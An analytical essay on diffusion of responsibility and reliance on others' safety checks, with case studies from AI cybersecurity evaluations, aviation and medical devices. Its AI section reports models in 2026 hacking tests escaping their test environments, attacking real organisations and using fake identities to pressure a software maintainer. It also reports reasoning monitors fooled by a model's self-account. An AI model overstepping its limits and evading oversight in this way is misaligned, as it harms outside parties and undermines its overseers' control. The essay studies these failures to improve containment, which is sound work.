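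Resignations leave more of a record. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of highly advanced AI, after both of its leaders resigned. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" (reported by the television station ABC15). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned that September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

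People also leave for reasons unrelated to danger. Half of the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left by February 2026. One moved to OpenAI, one started an investment firm and one left because of ill health (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's departure is more informative because he gave up Anthropic shares by leaving. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of them would have become his, although he kept his OpenAI equity. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, so his resignation is evidence of how he judged the race as a whole rather than of a bad test result that the company had ignored.

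A resignation removes one sceptic from the staff but rarely stops the project, since the company can hire someone more comfortable with the risk. A resignation can even increase the number of organisations able to go ahead, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about its governance and then built another frontier AI developer.

People who speak out about AI risk or attend events about it also select themselves, so onlookers should not simply adopt the dissenters' estimates either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event began with a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The wording differed, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but self-selection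 probably explains much of the gap.

### Are the builders really the least worried?

Many staff and leaders at frontier AI developers think the danger is substantial, which suggests that these developers aren't simply the organisations that worried least. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one insider's impression, but it is consistent with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI development could outrun people's ability to control it.

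Some heads of AI companies put the risk about as high as outside experts do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, including 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10–30% from Elon Musk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneers who warn about the danger, gave 10–20% and 20%. Yann LeCun put it below 0.01%. Each person may mean something different by catastrophe, so small differences are meaningless, but the list doesn't show that builders as a group see little risk.

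The unilateralist's curse doesn't require those who go ahead to have underestimated the risk. It selects for people who overrate a project's value, and they can do that by overrating its benefits while judging its dangers correctly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, mostly at universities, fits this possibility. It found that 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in an earlier survey, but the two groups largely agreed about the main harms. Researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to think that the public worries too much.

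That survey can't show whether optimists choose to work on AI or people become optimistic through working on it, and researchers may be optimistic because they know more. Only 7.6% of the researchers invited took part. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that the share was similar in universities and industry. This gives no sign that industry attracts less worried researchers, but a question about people's greatest worry can't show how many consider the danger serious.

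Developers may also be too optimistic about themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer enters the race because it believes that its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own. This motive is partly competitive, but it also depends on a judgment that can be wrong. If many groups consider building frontier AI and only those most confident in their own safeguards do so, the ones that go ahead will tend to have overrated them. Even if they all take the danger seriously, their confidence that they can manage it may be unreliable.

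## Why does each party assume that another has checked?

Organisations can overrate their own safeguards, and they can also count on safeguards that nobody has put in place. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the drop in each party's effort when others could also act or check. When several organisations could examine a risk, each may expect another to do it, and this seems more sensible the more capable the others look. If they all think this way, nobody examines the risk and the coverage condition fails, even though any of them would honestly tell an onlooker that somebody had checked.

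### One listener or five

The idea comes from research on emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University for what they said was a discussion of the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom to other students, whose voices were recordings. One of them mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing. The researchers varied how many other listeners there seemed to be and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

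| Listeners, including the student | Students who went for help before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column assumes that the listeners acted independently and combines their chances as in the earlier calculation of how often at least one of several actors starts a project. By this measure, the victim was no more likely to get help from five listeners than from one. Help from five was also slower. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had about an even chance of having gone for help, while a group of five had practically none. Two of the conditions had only 13 students each and the other had only 26, so the close match in the last column is partly luck.

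Darley and Latané suggested that each listener feels only part of the duty to help and expects only part of any blame. Listeners who can't see one another can also tell themselves that "somebody else must be doing something". The students who stayed in their rooms were worried about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was being taken care of. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still torn about whether to help.

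The students also said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. A company that sincerely denies relying on its partners' checks could be wrong in the same way.

Later research has narrowed the finding. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined more than 100 results from over 7,700 participants and confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. The newspaper story that prompted the original experiment, which claimed that 38 New Yorkers watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and did nothing, also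 turned out to be largely wrong.

The footage is consistent with the experiment, because Philpot and colleagues counted whether anyone helped, not how likely each person was to help. It does show that a victim can be better off with more bystanders. But people at a street fight can see the danger and whether anyone else is dealing with it. An organisation that skips a safety check usually sees nothing wrong and can't see whether its partner has skipped it too, so its position is closer to that of the students in their separate rooms.

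### Does a second inspection help?

Experiments on inspection more closely resemble organisations checking a risk. Cymek (2018) asked people to watch an automated system for failures, either alone or in pairs with the same duty. People who shared the duty checked less often and missed more failures, so a pair did no better than one person.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. Their 42 participants searched circuit boards for defects, and some received boards that the robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. Participants working after it found 3.3 of those five on average, while participants working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers concluded that people with a robot partner had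 probably looked less attentively.

A second check is still worth having, even if the second checker relaxes. On these figures, people working alone missed 16% of the five defects, and people working after the robot missed 34%. If the robot catches 90% of all defects, the robot and a relaxed human together miss 3.4%, compared with 1.6% if the human stays fully alert and 16% if the human works alone. Relaxing does serious harm only if the first inspection never took place, because the less attentive second inspection is then the only one.

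In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that posting more guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each new guard is another person who might help a thief from the inside. If 1% of guards would do so, a team of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them, and a team of 20 has about an 18% chance. Guards may also grow lax because they expect their colleagues to be alert, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks elsewhere. Sagan did not claim that backups always make a site less secure. Whether another guard helps depends on how large these effects are at that site.

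The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the *problem of many hands*: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that individuals remain responsible for what they contributed, unless they have a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their own fault. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively. The difficulty of assigning blame afterwards can also weaken checks beforehand, since people who don't expect to be blamed have less reason to check.

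### The tests that should have been offline

In 2026 a failure of this type came to light at some of the best-resourced organisations in AI. The firm Irregular tests how good unreleased models are at hacking. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into the simulated network of a fictional company and retrieve hidden information. Developers want to know how dangerous a model could be if misused, so for these tests they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this is safe only if the exercise is properly contained.

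In some of Irregular's exercises, machines that should have been offline had a live internet connection. In a small number of runs, models left the simulated network and broke into the systems of real organisations.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything.

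Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. Meta confirmed in early August that it was also affected, and Google confirmed the same in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four developers in late July, but Anthropic says it found its incidents itself and informed Irregular.

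One company's disclosure led to a search that uncovered a fault affecting four developers. In the meantime, the public had little information. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the firm in early August whether the problem had affected any other clients, and a spokesperson declined to go into details. Anyone who took Google's silence as a sign that its tests had gone well would have been wrong for about six weeks. Irregular later said it had waited for its customers' public statements before giving its own account, out of respect for their processes.

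### Who thought the tests were isolated?

Anthropic believed that the exercises were offline and told the models so in its instructions. It says that neither company knew about the faulty configuration, which it attributes to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It does not describe what each side had understood.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise calls the internet access unintentional. Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's set-up and assumptions with customers, to prevent misunderstandings. In November the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. In their written accounts, neither Anthropic nor Irregular names anyone responsible for confirming that the machines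 were offline.

In one exercise, Irregular also gave a fictional company a name that matched the address of a little-known real website. It normally checks that such names don't belong to real companies, but it missed this site. When models couldn't reach the simulated target, or drifted away from it, some found the real company instead.

Several checks could have caught the fault, and either company could have made most of them. Anthropic lists testing every route to the internet before the exercises began, watching the logs while they ran, and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards.

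The first of these would have been by far the most effective. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen records for a 95% chance of finding even one incident. Automated alarms do poorly too, because models in these exercises are supposed to attack things, and ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly all of that activity. Trying to connect to the internet from a test machine, however, takes moments and reveals the fault whether or not any model has misbehaved. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), described preventing internet access as a matter of "basic control measures".

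Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations on several models. A single run in Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so nobody can have had much time to study the results before they were due.

Diffusion of responsibility may not have caused the failure. A firm working alone and in a hurry could also forget a setting, and neither company has published what its staff thought the other was doing. But the arrangement had the features that made the students in the seizure experiment slow to act. Two parties could have checked, neither could easily see whether the other had, and nothing looked wrong. The arrangement also had two of the features Sagan warned about. Several developers depended on one firm's environment, so a single mistake affected them all, and because they were confident that the environment was sealed, removing the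 models' other safeguards seemed safe.

Anthropic's response suits the problem of many hands. It said that many factors contributed, but it approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It has since set requirements that outside testers must meet before running its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation and monitoring with its testers. If each party treats a check as entirely its own job, both may do it, but repeating a check that takes a few minutes is very little extra work.

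### A model that made the same inference

One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, reasoned much as a trusting onlooker would. It recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but continued the attack. In a longer analysis published in September, Anthropic found that the model had assumed the company was a permitted target because the test network could reach it and it had the same name as the fictional company. The model almost never questioned this assumption.

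Nobody had examined the network and closed off everything that was out of bounds, which would have made an open connection good evidence of permission. Without that check, the connection was no evidence of what the model was allowed to do. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

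At least one victim may also have trusted too readily. Anthropic believes that a security company's automated system assumed software from a well-known public software library was safe, and so installed harmful software that a Claude model had put there.

### Anthropic's second reading

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). It wrote that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because they had instructions saying they were offline. It also took some comfort that its newest model, an internal research version, had stopped its attack after realising the target was real.

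Anthropic revised this reading on September 9. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes after altering the evidence the models saw. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, was the worst case. Making it clearer that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It now seemed that the research model might have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

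Irregular, by contrast, says that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real website lacked common protections and most frontier models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable point about capabilities. But Anthropic's reruns are better evidence about behaviour, and they suggest that the open connection was only part of the problem.

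Sealing the test environment and making the model behave well each reduce the harm if the other fails, so the people responsible for either protection can regard the other as the backup and their own as less urgent. In these incidents both protections failed at once, and Anthropic's own pre-release testing had given no warning that its models might behave so badly.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The systems that watch a model live and can block its actions caught them reliably. But a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. These monitors failed the independence condition because their verdict relied on the account of the model they were checking.

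The July search missed a set of records from machines that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. They revealed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. The fault had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months, even though Anthropic was running these tests because it took the danger seriously.

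Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity. A search that wide probably didn't miss many comparable incidents, although having Claude look for Claude's misconduct isn't fully independent either. The prospect of showing the records to an outsider had exposed the gap in the first search.

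### When the connection was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the same month. Models in one of its cybersecurity tests took 19 actions outside the intended limits, some of them directed at real people. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code accepted into a publicly used software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigation found no resulting harm.

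| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | A mistake | Deliberate |
| Instructions to the models | You are offline | Some systems are off limits, but no rules on using the internet |
| How the problem came to light | Anthropic searched old records | AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers |
| Time from first known incident to discovery | About six months | Three days |
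| Share of runs with incidents | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 122 |

The last row involved different tasks, so it doesn't show that deliberate access is so much more dangerous. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 alone as 9 out of 43 runs.

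AISI itself decided to open the connection, so that models could download tools and work under conditions like those of a real attacker. This was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An onlooker who sees an organisation continue an established practice may be right that someone checked the risk, but that check may have been for much weaker models.

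AISI hadn't told the models how they could use the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. So AISI was partly relying on the developers' training to keep the models within bounds. The developers, in turn, let AISI switch off their cybersecurity filters because it was a trusted tester.

That trust in training was misplaced, at least for this model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

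AISI's defences did better than Irregular's in some ways. Its general security monitoring raised an alert, staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. But the monitoring was not designed to follow a test as it ran. The software maintainer who rejected the code worked for none of the organisations involved and did not assume that somebody else had vetted it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

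AISI described itself as a capable organisation with strong safety practices, but added that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely". It paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the organisation had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and revised how it designs them. It was then able to resume most of its testing. Staff used to give models internet access by default, but must now justify doing so.

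In a later post, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards to contain a test. Under this approach, the people who build the environment can't count on the model to behave well if their own controls fail.

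Although a completely sealed test is safer to run, Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model could do. According to Semafor, Irregular nevertheless cut off access entirely after the incidents and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing models. The firm says that it has fixed the original fault and is adding further layers of protection, but CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that it gave few details of the fix. Outsiders therefore still mostly have to take the firm's word on whether the tests are now secure.

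## What happened when regulators and buyers relied on an industry's own checks?

Regulators rely on industry every day, as AISI did when it relied partly on the developers' training to keep models within bounds. In *regulatory reliance*, an authority bases its decision on checks by industry or another authority. An onlooker may mistake the approval for a second opinion, though the authority may have seen little beyond the company's own account.

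Three cases from aviation and medicine show how relying on an industry's own checks can fail. They are well known because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such reliance fails.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of a 1960s airliner, entered service in May 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and kept reactivating while the pilots tried to counteract it.

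The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. But US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported that Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners.

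The US transport secretary appointed a committee of five experts to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. According to its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the FAA at first gave Boeing 35 of the 737 MAX project's 93 certification plans and kept the other 58, including the flight controls. The FAA handed over more plans as it gained confidence in the design. By 2016 Boeing was handling 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

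### What the FAA did not know

Boeing first designed a fairly mild version of MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it act at low speeds and move the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down, much further. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that Boeing never re-analysed what would happen if the redesigned system failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing also had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents.

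Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved this request learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request. According to Courthouse News, a government watchdog found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the redesign, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not.

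The FAA also lacked the result of a 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the four-second assumption, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem. The difference matters because MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. The stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome, but it would reach the redesigned system's limit of 2.5 degrees within ten seconds.

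The FAA's certification engineers had examined only a milder version of MCAS than the one that flew. Their review was also weak at detecting problems, because a regulator that assumes pilots react in four seconds will miss a danger that appears when they take ten.

### Why warnings inside Boeing did not stop the project

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

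Others in that role raised concerns about MCAS, but the House committee found that these did not reach the FAA. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 colleagues discounted the concerns one raised after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

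These employees had relevant expertise and identified the danger. The stopping condition failed because their findings went to colleagues with a schedule to keep. The people checking for the FAA were also not independent, because they worked for the company.

After the first crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

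The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Both findings can be true because the process tested whether the aircraft complied with the rules. Passengers wanted to know whether it was safe, so the shared-standard condition also failed.

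### How other countries followed the FAA, and then stopped

Many countries had approved the MAX before the first crash without inspecting it independently. By international convention, the country where an aircraft is designed leads its certification, and other countries mostly confirm the result, concentrating on whatever looks new or unusual.

Foreign authorities could also repeat the FAA's omissions. The Special Committee found that some based their pilot-training programmes on FAA reports meant only for US airlines. The FAA board that assessed training needs for the MAX was not fully aware of what MCAS did, so an authority that relied on its report had no reason to ask for training on MCAS. Brazil's regulator, however, made its own assessment and, according to press reports from 2019, listed MCAS among the changes that pilots had to learn about.

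This pattern ended within three days of the second crash. According to AirInsight's timeline, China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on March 11, the day after the crash, and Europe and India followed on March 12. The FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. On March 13 Canada grounded the MAX, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths, and the FAA did the same later that day.

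Some of the groundings were also not independent judgments, since no regulator wanted to be the last to act. But the first authorities to act had good reason to do so without the satellite data. Two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and grounding a safe aircraft for a few weeks does far less harm than flying a dangerous one.

Foreign regulators deferred less to the FAA afterwards. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the findings as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. European and Canadian authorities completed their own reviews before clearing it about two months later, and China's airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. These later approvals were better evidence of the plane's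 safety than the original ones, because regulators had shown that they were willing to disagree with the FAA. The FAA's second review was less independent than it should have been. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The regulator in the MAX case relied on a company, but for many medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on its own earlier decisions, some of which involved no tests on patients.

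When Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, it let products already on the market stay there. It also created a shorter route, called 510(k) clearance, for new devices that are "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The new device must have the same purpose and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new safety questions. Most devices that take this route need no clinical trial. The US Supreme Court observed in 1996 that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety", and that a review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full approval.

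Each newly cleared device can then serve as the comparison for the next. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced this chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The manufacturer, DePuy, did not have to test it in a clinical trial before selling it in the United States. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned because they failed more often than the alternatives.

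DePuy recalled the ASR XL implant and a related product in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one or the other. British records showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. Metal debris from the joint could also damage the surrounding tissue.

A chain of comparisons can go wrong even if each one is honest. Suppose that each new device is 5% more likely to fail than the last, a difference too small to notice in a quick review. After ten steps the latest device is 63% more likely to fail than the original, and after 20 steps it is about 2.7 times as likely, but nobody compares it with the original. And if nobody tested the original properly, showing that a new device is equally safe doesn't show that either one is safe.

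### Sixty-one meshes and two originals

Surgeons began inserting synthetic mesh through the vagina to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place. Some women suffered severe pain or had the mesh wear through the surrounding tissue. Heneghan and colleagues (2017) identified 61 mesh devices whose clearance ultimately rested on two products, from 1985 and 1996. The manufacturer of the 1996 product, the ProteGen sling, withdrew it in 1999 because of complications, but devices whose clearance traced back to it stayed on sale. The rules allow this, and even let a company cite a withdrawn product in a new application unless the FDA or a court forced that product off the market.

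Heneghan and colleagues found no new clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 devices at the time of clearance. Randomised trials typically appeared five years later. The FDA eventually issued 119 orders, each requiring a manufacturer to study how patients with a particular product were faring. In response to 79 of them, the manufacturer stopped selling the product. These withdrawals show how little evidence the manufacturers already had, but they don't prove that the products were harmful, since a study may cost more than a low-selling product earns. In 2019 the FDA halted sales of the remaining mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse because the companies had not shown that its benefits outweighed its risks.

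The FDA had cleared dozens of these products, but that number was almost meaningless to a surgeon choosing among them. The checks lacked coverage because there were no trials and nobody had examined how patients fared. They lacked independence because each clearance relied on earlier ones, going back to a few original products.

Clearance by equivalence has a reasonable purpose. Thousands of devices a year are minor variations on familiar ones, and a full trial of each new syringe would waste money and delay improvements. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) found that 71% of devices in the FDA's most serious category of recalls had come through this route. This doesn't show that a device cleared this way is riskier, because far more devices are cleared by equivalence than go through full approval. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that equivalence to an earlier device can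 indicate risk as well as safety. They found that devices whose clearance relied on one that had undergone a recall of the most serious kind were about six times as likely as similar devices to undergo such a recall themselves.

### A sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals trusted

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large independent study had appeared, and the FDA had not reviewed it. Hospitals can check the software they buy on their own patients, which should make them less dependent on the seller.

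Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. A perfect model's result would be 100%, and random guessing would get 50%.

| | Epic's own testing | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Three health systems | One health system that had no part in developing the model |
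| How often the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher | 76–83% | 63% |

At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It still raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of the cases.

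Part of the gap arose because Epic's definition of when sepsis began depended partly on what doctors did, and the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, the model did about as well as a coin toss.

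Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model, as hospitals are supposed to do before using it. Tuning can change how many alerts staff receive, but moving the alert threshold doesn't change how well the model ranks patients. Still, one health system is a small sample, and a mediocre predictor can be useful in some settings. In a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the model's warnings.

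Epic had examined the right risk, but its test failed to detect the problem because it counted what doctors already knew towards the model's performance. Hundreds of hospitals relied on Epic's figures, so their decisions to use the model were not independent checks. A large hospital could have used its own records to do much the same analysis as Wong and colleagues.

In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more standard definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own patients. An onlooker therefore still can't assume that a hospital using such a model has checked it.

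### Does aviation's safety record vindicate delegation?

Regulators can't check everything themselves. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 people and organisations outside the FAA authorised to act for it, and about 1,340 staff in the agency's certification service. Engineers who leave industry for a regulator also gradually lose touch with new technology. The committee warned that dismantling delegation could make flying more dangerous, because the FAA would fall behind and have less time for the riskiest questions.

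It also pointed to the death rate on US airlines, which fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. These figures make the system look somewhat better than it was. Two disasters made 1996 an unusually bad year, and the 2019 rate amounts to only about six deaths, so it excludes the 346 people who died on foreign airlines' MAX aircraft that fiscal year. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported that US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years, and that delegation is common practice among aviation authorities worldwide.

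The two panels disagreed about the FAA's oversight of the MAX. The Special Committee found that the FAA had chosen an appropriate level of involvement, whereas the international Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That can't be tested, but the international reviewers have the better case because they spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification records and could point to what the FAA had missed. The Special Committee mainly asked whether the FAA had followed its procedures, and described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory. The international reviewers still accepted delegation, writing that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently engaged.

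Much of aviation's success comes from what happens after approval. Between 2013 and 2017 the FAA issued 1,809 airworthiness directives, almost one a day. These are legally binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft or part. Certification evidently lets many flaws through, and the system stays safe because people find most of them before anyone dies. Manufacturers must report certain defects, airlines share data, and flight recorders usually survive a crash. After an accident, investigators independent of the manufacturer and the regulator publish what went wrong.

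Delegation also works best when designs change slowly. When a part has flown safely for decades, a company employee can approve another like it with little risk. The regulator can then concentrate on what is new, provided it can tell what is new. MCAS got past the regulator partly because Boeing presented it as an extension of an existing system, whose software had flown safely for 200 million hours but did something different.

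Manufacturers have strong reasons to avoid crashes. The 737 MAX crisis cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion, not counting indirect costs. The threat of such losses probably prevents a good deal of carelessness, but it didn't outweigh the pressure to finish the MAX on time and avoid requiring simulator training for pilots.

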